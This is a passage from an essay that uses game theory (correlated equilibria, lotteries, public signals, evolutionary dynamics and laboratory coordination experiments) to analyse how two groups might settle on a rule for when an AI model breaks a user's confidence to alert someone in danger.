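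Sugden thinks Lewis's condition helps explain why people come to see a convention as morally binding. People who expect others to conform resent a deliberate breach that harms them, and bystanders sympathize. An owner would resent an intruder who fought, but an intruder would hardly resent an owner who gave way. Vanderschraaf drops the condition and can still explain why both keep to the convention, but he needs another explanation for why the owner might feel a duty to fight.

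### Correlated equilibrium

Vanderschraaf's other change to Lewis's theory, which matters more for R1 and R2, is to let a convention depend on a signal from outside the game. Lewis had already discussed traffic lights, where drivers stop on red and go on green. No driver controls the light, but each can use it to predict what the others will do.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Suppose a signal recommends a choice to each player, and everyone knows how likely each combination of recommendations is. Let fᵢ be the recommendation to player i and f₋ᵢ the recommendations to everyone else. Let g be any plan for departing from one's own recommendation, such as "always act on R1" or "do the opposite of what the signal recommends". The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every plan g,

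E[uᵢ(fᵢ, f₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(fᵢ), f₋ᵢ)].

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and E denotes expected value. The left side is player i's expected payoff from following the signal, and the right side is the expected payoff from using the plan g while everyone else follows the signal. The equilibrium is strict if every plan that would change the player's behavior gives a lower expected payoff. The plan g can depend only on the player's own recommendation, because that may be all the player knows. The condition is equivalent to saying that no player, whatever recommendation they receive, can expect to do better by departing from it.

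In 1995, Vanderschraaf defined a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which everyone wants their intended action to be common knowledge. This condition holds for R1 and R2, since a group about to act on R1 wants the other group to know. It fails in chicken, where a player about to give way would rather the other player expected a fight.

His 1998 definition drops that requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge describes it, a convention is a strict equilibrium together with common knowledge that everyone follows it and that everyone would have followed a different one if their beliefs about each other had been different. The second condition keeps Lewis's idea that a convention is arbitrary. The equilibrium can be correlated, so "stop on red, go on green" counts as a single convention.

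Skyrms points out that Vanderschraaf's concept of convention differs from Lewis's if the game stays the same. When drivers' only options are to stop or go, a Nash equilibrium requires them to choose independently, and drivers who watch the same light don't. Skyrms agrees that the traffic convention can also be described as Lewis saw it, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which "stop on red, go on green" is one of each driver's options.

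### Tossing a coin between R1 and R2

Suppose the two groups agree to toss a fair coin in public and to both adopt R1 if it lands on heads and R2 if it lands on tails. The privacy group gets 10 or 6 with equal probability, so it expects 8. The protection group gets 4 or 7, so it expects 5.5. The table compares these expected payoffs with what each group would expect if it ignored the coin while the other group followed it.

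| Plan | Privacy group | Protection group |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 8 | 5.5 |
| Always act on its own favorite | 5 | 3.5 |
| Always act on the other group's favorite | 3 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, a group that ignored the result would get 0. Following the coin is therefore the best plan for both groups, which makes this a strict correlated equilibrium. Nobody has to hold either group to a promise afterwards, because R1 and R2 are both strict equilibria.

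Since a shared coin always produces a match, both groups also do better than in the mixed equilibrium, where their expected payoffs are 3.75 and about 2.55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates a similar gain for the restaurant game, where a shared coin raises each person's expected payoff from 2/3 to 1.5.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it lands on heads with probability h, the privacy group expects 6 + 4h and the protection group expects 7 − 3h. Both groups would follow the result for any value of h, because each prefers any match to a mismatch.

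No lottery can give a group more than its favorite rule would, so the privacy group prefers R1 to a fair coin toss and the toss to R2, while the protection group has the opposite order. Both groups prefer every possible result to having no rule, and neither R1 nor R2 is better than the toss for both, so in Gaus's terms "toss a coin" is one more member of the optimal eligible set. Someone who favors the lottery still has to explain why the group that expects to win without it should agree to it.

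### Public and private signals in chicken

A public coin isn't always an improvement on separate randomizing. Skyrms illustrates correlation with this version of chicken:

| | Give way | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Hold firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player gives way with probability 2/3 and expects 7 × 2/3 = 4⅔. Skyrms gives 4⅓, which appears to be a slip. The difference matters because if a fair coin decides who gives way, each player expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4½, which is more than 4⅓ but less than 4⅔.

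The coin prevents the worst outcome, in which both players hold firm, but it also prevents the outcome in which both give way. In Skyrms's matrix, the two players get a total of 12 when both give way and 9 when only one does. In the earlier lobbying contest, the total is 6 whether one group gives way or both do, and a coin gives each group 3 on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

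Aumann showed that private recommendations can do better still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a story in which a friend hides a pea under one of three walnut shells. Depending on which shell the pea is under, the friend advises both players to give way, or only one of them, or only the other. Each player knows the scheme but hears only their own advice.

With Skyrms's payoffs, a player advised to hold firm knows the other has been told to give way, so the player gets 7 by following the advice and 6 by ignoring it. A player advised to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or hold firm. On average, following the advice then yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and holding firm yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore follow the advice, and each expects a payoff of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

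The advice has to be private, because if both players heard that both were supposed to give way, either could raise their payoff from 6 to 7 by holding firm. A mediator could use private advice in a lobbying contest with payoffs like Skyrms's, if both sides trusted the mediator.

It would add nothing to the choice between R1 and R2. Both groups get 0 unless they match, so the best any signal can do is make them match every time, and a public coin flip already does that. Secrecy would also defeat the purpose of an AI rule, since people have to know the rule to rely on it.

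### A lottery for a lasting rule

A developer could use a lottery once to choose the rule that its assistant will follow for years. Drawing again for each conversation would be much less useful. A user who saw the result at the start of a chat would know whether to speak freely, but his sister would not know whether to expect an alert. If nobody saw the result until danger arose, the assistant would again be unpredictable.

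The case for a lottery is strongest when the alternative is a lasting split. In the earlier example of two equal groups that meet at random, the split gives them 5 and 3.5. The lottery raises this to 8 and 5.5, and even the group that loses the toss is better off than in the split.

A group that expects to win might also agree to a coin toss if the argument could otherwise end without a common rule. Suppose the privacy group thinks that, without the coin, there is a 70% chance of R1, a 10% chance of R2 and a 20% chance of no common rule. It then expects 7.6, less than the 8 it expects from the coin. If it thought those chances were 85%, 10% and 5%, it would expect 9.1 and refuse.

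People can accept a coin toss between the two rules without thinking the rules equally good. A member of the protection group can believe that R1 is seriously wrong and still prefer an even chance of R2 to years in which nobody can count on an alert. Some people will object that a coin shouldn't decide whether a friend learns that someone is in danger. This objection is harder to answer when it comes from people who think it wrong to gamble with other people's safety at all. If they rank the lottery below having no rule, the lottery isn't eligible, even though each rule is eligible on its own.

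The losing group will follow the result but will want another toss. After heads, the protection group has 4 and would expect 5.5 from a new toss. After tails, the privacy group has 6 and would expect 8. Skyrms describes a related idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who lets anyone call for the social contract to be renegotiated at any time. A contract that leaves some people badly off may then not last, even though no one could gain by breaking it alone.

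A lottery over AI rules would therefore need a fixed term, or at least a developer known to refuse early redraws. If each term ended with a switch to the other rule, the groups would be taking turns. The draw also has to be credible. A developer that tossed the coin in private could announce whichever result it liked, so it would do better to name a public source of random numbers in advance.

### Rules that depend on a public fact

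A fact about the conversation can serve as the signal, just as a coin toss can. The rule might be R1 for adults and R2 for minors, or R1 in one country and R2 in another. OpenAI's practice of notifying parents about teenagers with linked accounts already depends partly on age.

Such a fact can work better than a coin toss if it is correlated with what people care about. Suppose half of all conversations take place on legal advice services and half on school tutoring services. The privacy group cares most about confidentiality in legal matters, and the protection group cares most about children. As in the running example, the payoffs below average (10, 4) if R1 applies everywhere and (6, 7) if R2 does.

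| Arrangement | Legal advice | School tutors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 everywhere | 12, 5 | 8, 3 | 10, 4 |
| R2 everywhere | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 6, 7 |
| R1 for legal advice, R2 for tutors | 12, 5 | 7, 8 | 9.5, 6.5 |
| R2 for legal advice, R1 for tutors | 5, 6 | 8, 3 | 6.5, 4.5 |
| One fair coin for all services | 8.5, 5.5 | 7.5, 5.5 | 8, 5.5 |

If a mismatch still gives both groups 0, every arrangement in the table is an equilibrium, including the perverse one, which applies each rule where it does the least good. Biologists have similarly noticed that the territorial convention "the intruder fights and the owner backs down" would prevent fights just as well as the usual one. Gaus's second elimination removes the perverse arrangement here, since both groups prefer R1 for legal advice and R2 for tutors.

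That arrangement is also better than the coin for both groups. They still disagree, because each would get more if its favorite rule applied everywhere, but only half a point more. The privacy group would get 10 rather than 9.5 from R1, and the protection group would get 7 rather than 6.5 from R2.

### Signals that people misread or manipulate

Everyone has to follow the same signal and read it the same way. Lewis noted that the residents of Oberlin could have used another difference between the two people on a dropped call, such as having the older one ring back. Herrmann and Skyrms compare the payoffs in the property contest when each person fights or backs down according to some visible trait. Two people who use the same trait in the same way get 2 each on average. They get 1.5 if they use different traits, and 1 if they use the same trait in opposite ways.

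Mistakes reduce the payoffs more in the choice between R1 and R2. If each group followed its own fair coin, they would match half the time and have expected payoffs of 4 and 2.75. If they read the same coin in opposite ways, they would never match and would get nothing.

The facts that a developer might use differ in who can observe them and how easily someone could manipulate them.

| Signal | Who can observe it | How someone could manipulate it |
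|---|---|---|
| Public lottery | Anyone who hears the result | Rig the draw or demand another |
| User's age | The user and close relatives, but often not the developer | Give a false date of birth |
| Jurisdiction | The developer in most cases, but not always the person who gets an alert | Disguise the user's location |
| Type of service | Anyone who knows which product the user has | Relabel the product |

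Suppose the rule depends on a fact that the two groups sometimes read differently. For simplicity, assume that R1 and R2 each apply half the time, and that the groups' readings disagree in a fraction e of cases, equally often in each direction. When its reading points to R1, the protection group expects a payoff of 4(1 − e) from R1 and 7e from R2, so it follows the signal only if e is below 4/11, or about 36%. When its reading points to R2, the privacy group follows the signal if e is below 3/8, or 37.5%.

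The groups can therefore keep using a poor signal for longer than is good for them. The privacy group's expected payoff is 8(1 − e), so it would be better off with R2 everywhere once e passes 25%. The protection group's is 5.5(1 − e), so it would be better off with R1 everywhere once e passes about 27%. If the readings disagree 30% of the time, each group does worse by following the signal than it would if both used the other group's favorite rule, yet neither can gain by being the only one to ignore the signal.

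Manipulation is a separate problem. The equilibrium condition takes the signal as given, so it ensures that no one gains by ignoring the signal, but someone may still gain by changing it. Under R1 for adults and R2 for minors, a 15-year-old can claim to be 18 and get R1, while her parents still expect an alert. The developer could make the signal more reliable by asking for identity documents, but members of the privacy group may dislike handing over documents about as much as they dislike alerts.

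Outsiders can more easily observe the type of service, but the developer chooses the label. A company that didn't want to send alerts could call its school tutor a general assistant.

### When the signal becomes the dispute

Even if both groups accept that the rule should depend on age, they may disagree about the cutoff. Suppose 90% of users are 18 or over, 5% are 16 or 17, and 5% are younger. The payoffs are the usual ones for every age, and the groups must choose whether R1 begins at 16 or 18.

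| | Protection group uses 16 | Protection group uses 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy group uses 16** | 9.8, 4.15 | 9.3, 3.95 |
| **Privacy group uses 18** | 9.3, 3.95 | 9.6, 4.3 |

This is another impure coordination game. The privacy group prefers 16, the protection group prefers 18, and both would rather share either cutoff than use different ones. But much less is at stake, because the choice between them affects only 5% of users. If the groups fail to agree, the privacy group loses at most half a point, compared with 10 points in the original game.

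The size of the new dispute depends on how often the rival signals disagree. A choice between age and jurisdiction could affect most users, so it might be nearly as hard to settle as the choice between R1 and R2. The groups also have reason to dispute the odds of a lottery, because each extra percentage point on R1 raises the privacy group's expected payoff by 0.04 and lowers the protection group's by 0.03. A group that makes up 60% of the public may well ask for 60% of the tickets.

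Some signals have an advantage because people already use them for other purposes. Where 18 is the legal age of adulthood, nearly everyone knows it and expects others to know it. Even odds stand out in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that researchers have made only limited progress in explaining how people come to have the common knowledge that an equilibrium requires, so using a familiar signal avoids the problem of establishing that knowledge for a new one. A familiar cutoff still favors one side. Here, the protection group gets the cutoff it wanted because legislators once chose 18 for reasons unrelated to AI.

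## Skyrms on how conventions are learned and evolve

Lewis and Vanderschraaf both explain what a convention is once a population has one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asks how a population gets one when nobody can arrange it. In *Chance Is All*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Skyrms said that Lewis had analyzed conventions at equilibrium, whereas he himself wanted to explain how people reach the equilibrium. According to Skyrms, Lewis saw the two projects as complementary.

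One of Lewis's examples shows what the second project adds. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and shows a red or green signal, and a receiver has to guess the state. Red could mean either state, with green meaning the other. Both systems work equally well, and the players have no language in which to choose between them. Skyrms simulated players who become more likely to repeat whatever has worked, and they soon settled on a meaning for each signal. Chance determines which system such players settle on, but Robin Pemantle and colleagues later proved that in this simplest version of the game, they end up with a perfect system with probability one.

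Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, similarly describes the social contract as a collection of norms, each a convention backed by sanctions. He expects different histories to produce different collections, so one country could end up with R1 and another with R2, even if their people are similar and neither reasoned badly. Traditional theories instead ask what rational people would agree to and generally assume a single answer.

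### Replicator dynamics

Skyrms usually starts from a simple model of change called replicator dynamics. In biology, individuals whose behavior earns more leave more offspring. In a culture, people copy those who are doing better. If x is the share of a group that acts on R1, then

dx/dt = x × (payoff from R1 − the group's average payoff).

R1 spreads within the group while its payoff is above the group's average and declines while its payoff is below it. If nobody in the group follows R1, it can't spread, because there is nobody to copy.

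Suppose that the interactions that matter are between the two groups, as when a user belongs to the privacy group and his sister to the protection group, and that people copy only members of their own group. At the start, 80% of the privacy group and 20% of the protection group act on R1. Members of the privacy group who act on R1 match the other person only 20% of the time and get 2 on average, while those who act on R2 get 4.8, so R1 becomes less common in that group. In the protection group, those who act on R1 get 3.2 on average and those who act on R2 get 1.4, so R1 becomes more common there.

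Each group is moving towards the other's favorite rule, and the outcome depends on which group first moves far enough to make the other turn back. If the share of the privacy group on R1 falls below 7/11 first, R2 becomes the better choice for the protection group, which turns back. If the share of the protection group on R1 rises above 3/8 first, the privacy group turns back instead. From this starting point, the privacy group crosses its threshold first and everyone ends up on R2. If 90% of the privacy group had started on R1, everyone would have ended up on R1.

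| Privacy group on R1 at the start | Protection group on R1 at the start | Rule that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | R1 |
| 60% | 30% | R2 |
| 50% | 50% | R1 |
| 50% | 45% | R2 |
| 80% | 20% | R2 |
| 90% | 20% | R1 |

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If every combination of starting shares were equally likely, R1 would take over about 51% of the time.

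In the equation, a larger payoff gap also means faster change. Doubling all the protection group's payoffs would not change the equilibria, but the group would adapt twice as fast. From the 80% and 20% start, it would then give way first, and R1 would take over instead of R2, so learning quickly is a disadvantage here. Neary's finding that faster learning never hurts a group concerns the very long run, in a population whose members occasionally act against their best reply.

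Communication can change the basins of attraction. Skyrms describes models in which players exchange signals with no fixed meaning before they act. These signals make cooperation much more likely to take over in a stag hunt, and they do the same for the equal split in a bargaining game where each player can demand a third, a half or two thirds of a resource. There is no equal split between R1 and R2, so such signals might help the two groups match without making the result more even.

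*The Evolution of Social Contracts* (Vlerick, 2020) argues that interaction within a society leads it to an equilibrium, while competition between societies favors the more efficient equilibria. Such competition could eventually remove the delayed alert, which both groups like less than R2. There is no similar reason to expect it to favor either R1 or R2 over the other, since neither is better for everyone.

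### Learning to take turns

People can do more than copy whoever is doing well. In an old model called fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has chosen each option, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and chooses the best reply.

Such a player can't keep up a pattern of turn-taking. If the groups have been alternating between R1 and R2, each has seen the other choose R1 half the time. At even odds each does better with its own favorite, so they mismatch and get nothing. *Conditional Universal Consistency* gives a similar example from a guessing game. If a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, a player who looks only at overall frequencies may win just half the time, even though a simple rule could win every time. The paper proposes judging learners by how well they do within subsets of the record, such as all the rounds that followed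 heads.

In *Learning to Take Turns*, Vanderschraaf and Skyrms (2003) extended fictitious play in the simplest way that lets players recognize patterns. They showed that players who use the new rule can learn to take turns without anyone proposing it. If R2 has always followed R1, each group expects the other to choose R2 after R1, and does best to choose R2 too. Alternating gives the groups 8 and 5.5 on average, the same as tossing a fair coin, without the risk that one group loses several tosses in a row.

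Players that can recognize patterns may still fail to form one. For an MIT course project, *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes*, Andalman and Kemp (2004) built programs that looked for patterns in an opponent's last seven moves. When playing copies of themselves, programs that settled on one plausible explanation of those moves sometimes fell into alternation, but programs that weighed every possible explanation did not. Two identical programs that never act at random can't alternate, because their moves are always mirror images and so never match.

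Skyrms discusses other learning rules in which the history of play takes the place of a public coin. In one, players track how much better each option would have done in the past and choose options in proportion to this regret. The overall pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, even if each player knows only their own payoffs. But that set includes bad equilibria as well as good ones, and Skyrms cites a proof that no efficient general method can find one better than the worst.

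### Turn-taking in a large population

Gaus doubted that turn-taking would work in large groups. Two players can remember what the other did last time, but in a population of millions, people meet strangers with different histories. A user who acted on R1 yesterday may meet one person who did the same and another who didn't.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this doubt. In its simulations, groups of two to ten simple learners competed for one prize. A learner who reached it alone got all of it. If several tied, each got a small share, and if everyone tied, they got nothing. Taking turns would have been best for the group, but the learners did worse than agents who moved at random on every measure of alternation, by up to 92% on one. Average rewards still often looked fair, because they don't show whether turns are predictable. Giving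 the learners a memory of past rounds helped in groups of ten but left a large shortfall in groups of five.

Their game is harder than the choice between R1 and R2, because only one learner can win at a time and the whole group has to take turns. With R1 and R2, everyone only needs to know which rule is in force. A developer could publish a calendar with R1 in odd years and R2 in even years, so nobody would have to discover the pattern.

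The calendar would still make the assistant less dependable around each change. Suppose people take three months to adjust to a new rule, and both groups get nothing during that time. If each rule lasts a year, they get nothing for a quarter of the time. The privacy group then averages 6, no better than under a permanent R2, and the protection group averages about 4.1, barely better than under a permanent R1. If each rule lasts six months, the averages fall to 4 and 2.75, and both groups would prefer either permanent rule.

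Longer turns reduce that loss but make the arrangement less fair to individuals. In Andalman and Kemp's example, two colleagues share a car, and each would rather the other drove. If they alternate, each gets a ride every other day. But a person who is in danger during an R1 year gains nothing from the alerts that others will receive in an R2 year.

If a user confides in the assistant in December under R1 and the danger continues into January, the developer also has to decide whether R2 covers what he said before the change. If it does, users will stop confiding well before the end of an R1 year. If it doesn't, the sister can't count on an alert about a danger disclosed under R1, even when R2 is in force.

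### How populations invent their signals

Vanderschraaf's conventions can depend on any signal that everyone observes, which leaves open why people use one signal and not another. The biologist Ilan Eshel pointed out that in the property contest, giving priority to the person with the longest thumb would prevent fights just as well as giving priority to the owner. Modelers usually pick one signal, such as ownership, and study what happens to it, but Herrmann and Skyrms let the population invent its own signal.

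Their model is an urn in which each ordinary ball stands for an individual, and individuals never die. At first it holds one individual who always fights, one who always backs down, and two special balls that produce new strategies. In each round, the modelers draw a ball. If it is ordinary, they pair off 1% of the population (or two individuals, if the population is small) to play the property contest, and add copies of each player in proportion to that player's payoff. If it is special, they add an individual with a new strategy, such as "fight if my thumb is longer than my opponent's" or its opposite. The next new strategy from that ball uses a different trait, so the possible signals never run out.

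After 100 rounds, a single invented strategy made up more than 75% of the population in only 5.6% of runs, while the two original strategies together dominated more than half of the runs. After 600 rounds, the most that the available computing power allowed, a single invented strategy had passed the 75% mark in 26.2% of runs. Populations that had found a convention also grew much larger, because two people who follow the same convention avoid both fights and mutual retreat.

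The first convention a population invented was the most likely to take over, but later ones often did. In 300 runs of 400 rounds each, 40.6% of the conventions that took over were not the first invented, and 21.2% were the third or later. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest interpreting the order of invention as an order of salience, with the most noticeable trait first. On that reading, people are more likely to build a convention on the most noticeable trait, but will often use another.

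The result suggests that the first signal developers use for an AI rule, perhaps the user's age, would have a head start over jurisdiction or type of service but might not prevail. But the urn model assumes that all traits work equally well, which is not true of these signals.

A new signal would also spread less easily in the choice between R1 and R2 than in the case of property. When half of a population always fights and half always backs down, the inventor of a new signal gets 1.5 on average, the same as everyone else. The signal can therefore survive until others use it too, and its users then get 2 when they meet each other. In the earlier split between two equal groups that meet at random, a member of the privacy group who was alone in following a fair coin would get 4 instead of 5, and a member of the protection group would get 2.75 instead of 3.5. If everyone already acted on R1,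 a member of either group who followed the coin alone would lose half their payoff. Few people would keep using a signal that lowered their payoff this much, so it would probably have to come from a developer or a legislature that could introduce it to many people at once.

### Committing to a lottery in advance

In a correlated equilibrium, people are willing to follow the signal even after they learn what it tells them to do. Skyrms also considers a weaker arrangement, the "quasi-convention", in which people decide whether to commit to a lottery before they know its result. They need only expect commitment to be better for them than any fixed alternative. He compares the signal in a correlated equilibrium to a mediator, whose advice people can refuse, and the lottery in a quasi-convention to an arbitrator, who makes the decision for them.

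In one of Skyrms's examples, Xena and Yvette can each contribute to something that benefits both. If one contributes 1 and the other nothing, the contributor gets 0 and the other gets 3. Tossing a coin to decide who contributes gives each an expected payoff of 1.5, while an equilibrium in which each contributes 0.25 gives each only 1. But once Xena has lost the toss, she could raise her payoff from 0 to 0.25 by contributing only half of what she promised. Skyrms calls this temptation "strains of commitment", a phrase he takes from Rawls, who argued that a society organized to maximize total well-being might leave some people so badly off that they would no longer honor its terms.

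A coin toss between R1 and R2 does not create this strain, because the losing group would get 0 by acting on its favorite rule alone. The strain appears if the losers have a better alternative than following the winning rule. Suppose members of the protection group could stop using AI assistants for personal matters and rely on a human helpline, which would give them 5 whatever the privacy group did. They would agree to the toss, because its expected payoff for them is 5.5. If they lost, they would get 4 under R1 and would do better to switch to the helpline. The same happens whenever their alternative is worth between 4 and 5.5. For the privacy group, the range is between 6 and 8.

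The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational person would keep to the plan anyway. On his theory of "resolute choice", people choose a plan as a whole and carry it out even when a step in it no longer looks attractive. Skyrms doubts that this describes most people, though he notes that many do keep commitments that turn out badly, at least when they lose little by it. He adds that software agents are resolute choosers because they do what their programmers tell them.

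People could therefore mostly rely on an assistant to apply R1 after the toss. It may be less dependable than the simple agents Skyrms had in mind, because developers train language models rather than writing out their behavior line by line. More importantly, the assistant's commitment does not bind the people who use it. Members of the losing group could switch to a rival assistant or lobby the developer to ignore the result, and the developer could change the assistant at any time.

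Some losers would also have moral grounds for backing out. A member of the protection group might accept a personal loss to keep a promise, but a promise to accept silence is also made on behalf of the people in danger under R1, who may never have agreed to the toss.

Skyrms concludes that quasi-conventions are too unstable to count as conventions on their own. They can last as parts of a larger convention, such as a norm of honoring lotteries that people enforce because they expect to need it again. A single lottery to settle an AI rule permanently would have little of this support.

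### Unequal groups

Several models suggest that a population can drift into conventions that disadvantage one group, even if the groups differ only by a visible label. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated people who bargained over a resource and remembered what people with each label had demanded before. Sometimes one group came to demand the larger share and the other to accept the smaller, and the pattern could last a very long time. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have studied groups of unequal size. Members of a minority meet the majority far more often than the majority meets them, so they learn to accommodate sooner and often end up with the smaller share, though under some conditions their faster learning helps them. The same can happen with R1 and R2. In the replicator example that starts from 80% and 20%, suppose one group is a fifth of the population. Its members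 then deal with the other group four times as often as the reverse, and adapt four times as fast. R1 takes over if the protection group is the minority, and R2 takes over if the privacy group is.

None of these models shows that the resulting rule is fair. Paternotte (2015), reviewing Skyrms's *Social Dynamics*, says such simulations typically explain how a behavior could have arisen. The simulations can refute a claim that people could never reach a common rule without an agreement. To show that a real population took the same path, researchers would need evidence about who copied whom and how quickly.

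Skyrms says that an evolutionary theory does not show what we ought to do or agree to, and adds that, "all pretense aside, traditional theories do not either". Gaus would accept the first claim but not the second, because his two eliminations are meant to show which rules everyone has reason to accept. If R1 prevailed because 90% rather than 80% of the privacy group started on it, that would explain why the protection group lives under R1. But that group's reason to accept R1 would still have to come from its own ranking of R1 above having no rule.

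## How people and language models play such games

Skyrms's models show how a population could come to share a rule. Laboratory experiments test what people do in impure coordination games. Usually two players each choose X or Y and earn money only if they match. One player earns more if both choose X, and the other earns more if both choose Y. The players weren't choosing rules for AI, so the results apply to R1 and R2 only to the extent that the situations are alike.

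### Why a noticeable option may not be enough

Lewis and Schelling expected people to coordinate on whatever stands out. In pure coordination games, players do match much more often when one option has a more noticeable label. But a small conflict of interest can undo this effect. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that when players' payoffs from a match differed by as little as 2%, they could match less often than if they had chosen at random.

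Players can do worse than chance only if the two sides lean in opposite directions. If a share p of one side and a share q of the other choose X, they match with probability

1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2),

which is below one half only if p and q lie on opposite sides of one half. The small difference in payoffs must therefore have pulled the two sides apart, even though each player stood to lose far more from a mismatch.

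The privacy group's payoff is 40% lower under R2 than under R1, and the protection group's is 43% lower under R1 than under R2. R1 may be simpler to state and easier to guess, but this is unlikely to get both groups to choose it, since a 2% difference in payoffs can stop players from coordinating on a noticeable label.

The order of moves may be a more reliable cue. In 1993, Russell Cooper and colleagues described one player as moving first, although the other could not see the move. This is strategically the same as choosing at the same time, yet players tended to coordinate on the first mover's preferred outcome. A developer that announces its rule first may therefore have an advantage even before anyone believes it is committed to that rule.

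### A public announcement

Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested whether a public signal helps players coordinate. They had 214 students in Hong Kong play 60 rounds of a game in which a match gave one player 9 points and the other 3, while a mismatch gave both nothing. In some sessions, a computer announced X or Y, with equal probability, to both players before each round. In others it announced @ or #, or made no announcement. The instructions never suggested following the announcements. Some students played each round with a random member of a small group, while others kept the same partner throughout.

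In the mixed equilibrium, players match 37.5% of the time and average 2.25 points. If both always follow the announcement, they always match and average 6 points. The table shows how often they actually matched.

| Announcement | Changing partners, all rounds | Changing partners, last 10 | Same partner, all rounds | Same partner, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| @ or # | 58% | 67% | 91% | 100% |
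| None | 55% | 60% | 87% | 80% |

When players changed partners, an announcement that named an option helped them coordinate much better. The symbols barely helped because players first had to agree on what each one meant, though in theory symbols could have worked just as well. Only five of the nine groups reached agreement, and two of those five gave the symbols the opposite meanings from the other three. A notice that names the rule, such as "this assistant tells no one", should therefore help people coordinate more than a badge whose meaning they have to work out.

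These announcements favored both sides equally over time. A developer that always announced R1 would be asking the protection group to accept its second choice every time, and the experiment did not test announcements that always favor one side. In earlier experiments that Duffy and colleagues review, people did not always follow recommendations, and they followed them less often when another equilibrium would have been better for everyone. A developer that announced the delayed alert might meet the same resistance, since both groups prefer R2 to it.

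Even without an announcement, players who changed partners sometimes drifted towards one side's favorite, though nobody had proposed it or had the power to impose it. In four of the nine groups, between 54% and 84% of all meetings ended with both players choosing X, which gave one side 9 points and the other 3.

According to Skyrms, laboratory experiments show that people learn conventions that depend on a signal. The experiments have not shown that people learn quasi-conventions, in which the loser of a lottery would do better to back out. A coin toss between R1 and R2 therefore has better experimental support if the losing group has no attractive alternative such as the human helpline.

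People may also be able to design a suitable signal themselves. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *Devices for Play of Strategic Games*, asked subjects to write recommendations for robot players that would be both efficient and fair. Most succeeded in the battle of the sexes, but only a minority did in two versions of chicken. These subjects had no reason to favor either robot, though, whereas advocates for R1 or R2 would want to win the lottery they were designing.

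### Partners who meet again

Players who kept the same partner matched often whether or not they had a signal, because many of them took turns. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, seven of the nine pairs who saw no announcements showed strong evidence of turn-taking. They usually switched between the two players' favorites every round, though one pair stayed on each favorite for about 30 rounds.

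Two pairs that did badly matched on the second player's favorite in about half of all rounds and never on the first player's. In the last ten rounds, the players in both pairs insisted on their own favorites, and one pair matched once while the other never did. The first player gave up 3 points each time by doing this. This didn't happen in every pair, since another settled on one player's favorite and stayed there. But some people will give up points to protest an outcome, and a strict equilibrium assumes they won't.

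In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) found less turn-taking among pairs at the California Institute of Technology, who played 40 rounds. In their equal game, a match gave one player 15 and the other 9, the same ratio as the privacy group's 10 and 6. In their unequal game, one match gave 20 and 10, the other gave 9 and 17, and a mismatch gave each player 3. Players could also choose numbers between the two options, with payoffs in between. Some players knew both payoffs, and others knew only their own.

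| Game | What players knew | Stayed on one match | Alternated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both players' payoffs | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Unequal | Both players' payoffs | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Equal | Own payoffs only | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Unequal | Own payoffs only | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Each row covers only about 20 pairs, so a single pair accounts for roughly five percentage points. Arifovic and Ledyard also classified pairs by their last four rounds, so they counted some pairs who took longer turns as staying on one match. The unequal game rewarded players more for getting their way, so the results can't separate the effect of inequality from that of a stronger temptation to hold out.

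With those reservations, the last row is the closest to R1 and R2. The two groups have unequal payoffs, and neither knows exactly how much the other values each rule. Under these conditions, only one pair alternated, and it took 18 rounds to start alternating.

In a typical pair that alternated, one player started alternating at once and the other followed. Arifovic and Ledyard reproduced this with simulated learners that kept whichever plans would have scored well so far. In the equal game, only 5% of simulated pairs alternated if neither learner started with a plan to alternate. If one did, 91% alternated, but if both did, only 61% alternated, because each began with its own preferred option and their choices kept failing to match. Two groups that each propose turn-taking could face the same difficulty over who goes first.

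These results apply most directly to a few parties who deal with each other repeatedly, such as a developer and the advocacy groups that lobby it. Most users of an assistant are strangers, more like the changing partners in Duffy and colleagues' study.

### Compromise and honest talk

A third option that gives both sides something could make matching easier. He and Wu (2020), in *Compromise and coordination*, added such an option to a repeated battle of the sexes. It helped players whose partners changed to match, but did not make the outcome more efficient. Players with fixed partners did worse because they settled on the compromise instead of learning to alternate between the two sides' preferred options, which would have paid more.

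The same could happen with R1 and R2. Suppose a third rule, with payoffs (7, 5), lets the assistant alert someone only if the user agrees at the time. Each group prefers it to the other group's favorite, so both might settle on it quickly. But alternating between R1 and R2 gives an average of (8, 5.5), which is better for both groups if switching doesn't reduce the payoffs. A compromise is most useful when taking turns isn't practical, as is often the case with a rule that millions of people rely on.

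Each group also needs to know what the other can accept before it can judge a compromise. People have an incentive to exaggerate, but they don't always do so. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), players who knew only their own payoffs could send messages before playing a battle of the sexes game. About 80% of messages about payoffs were truthful, whether one player or both could send them. Payoffs were higher when only one player could send messages.

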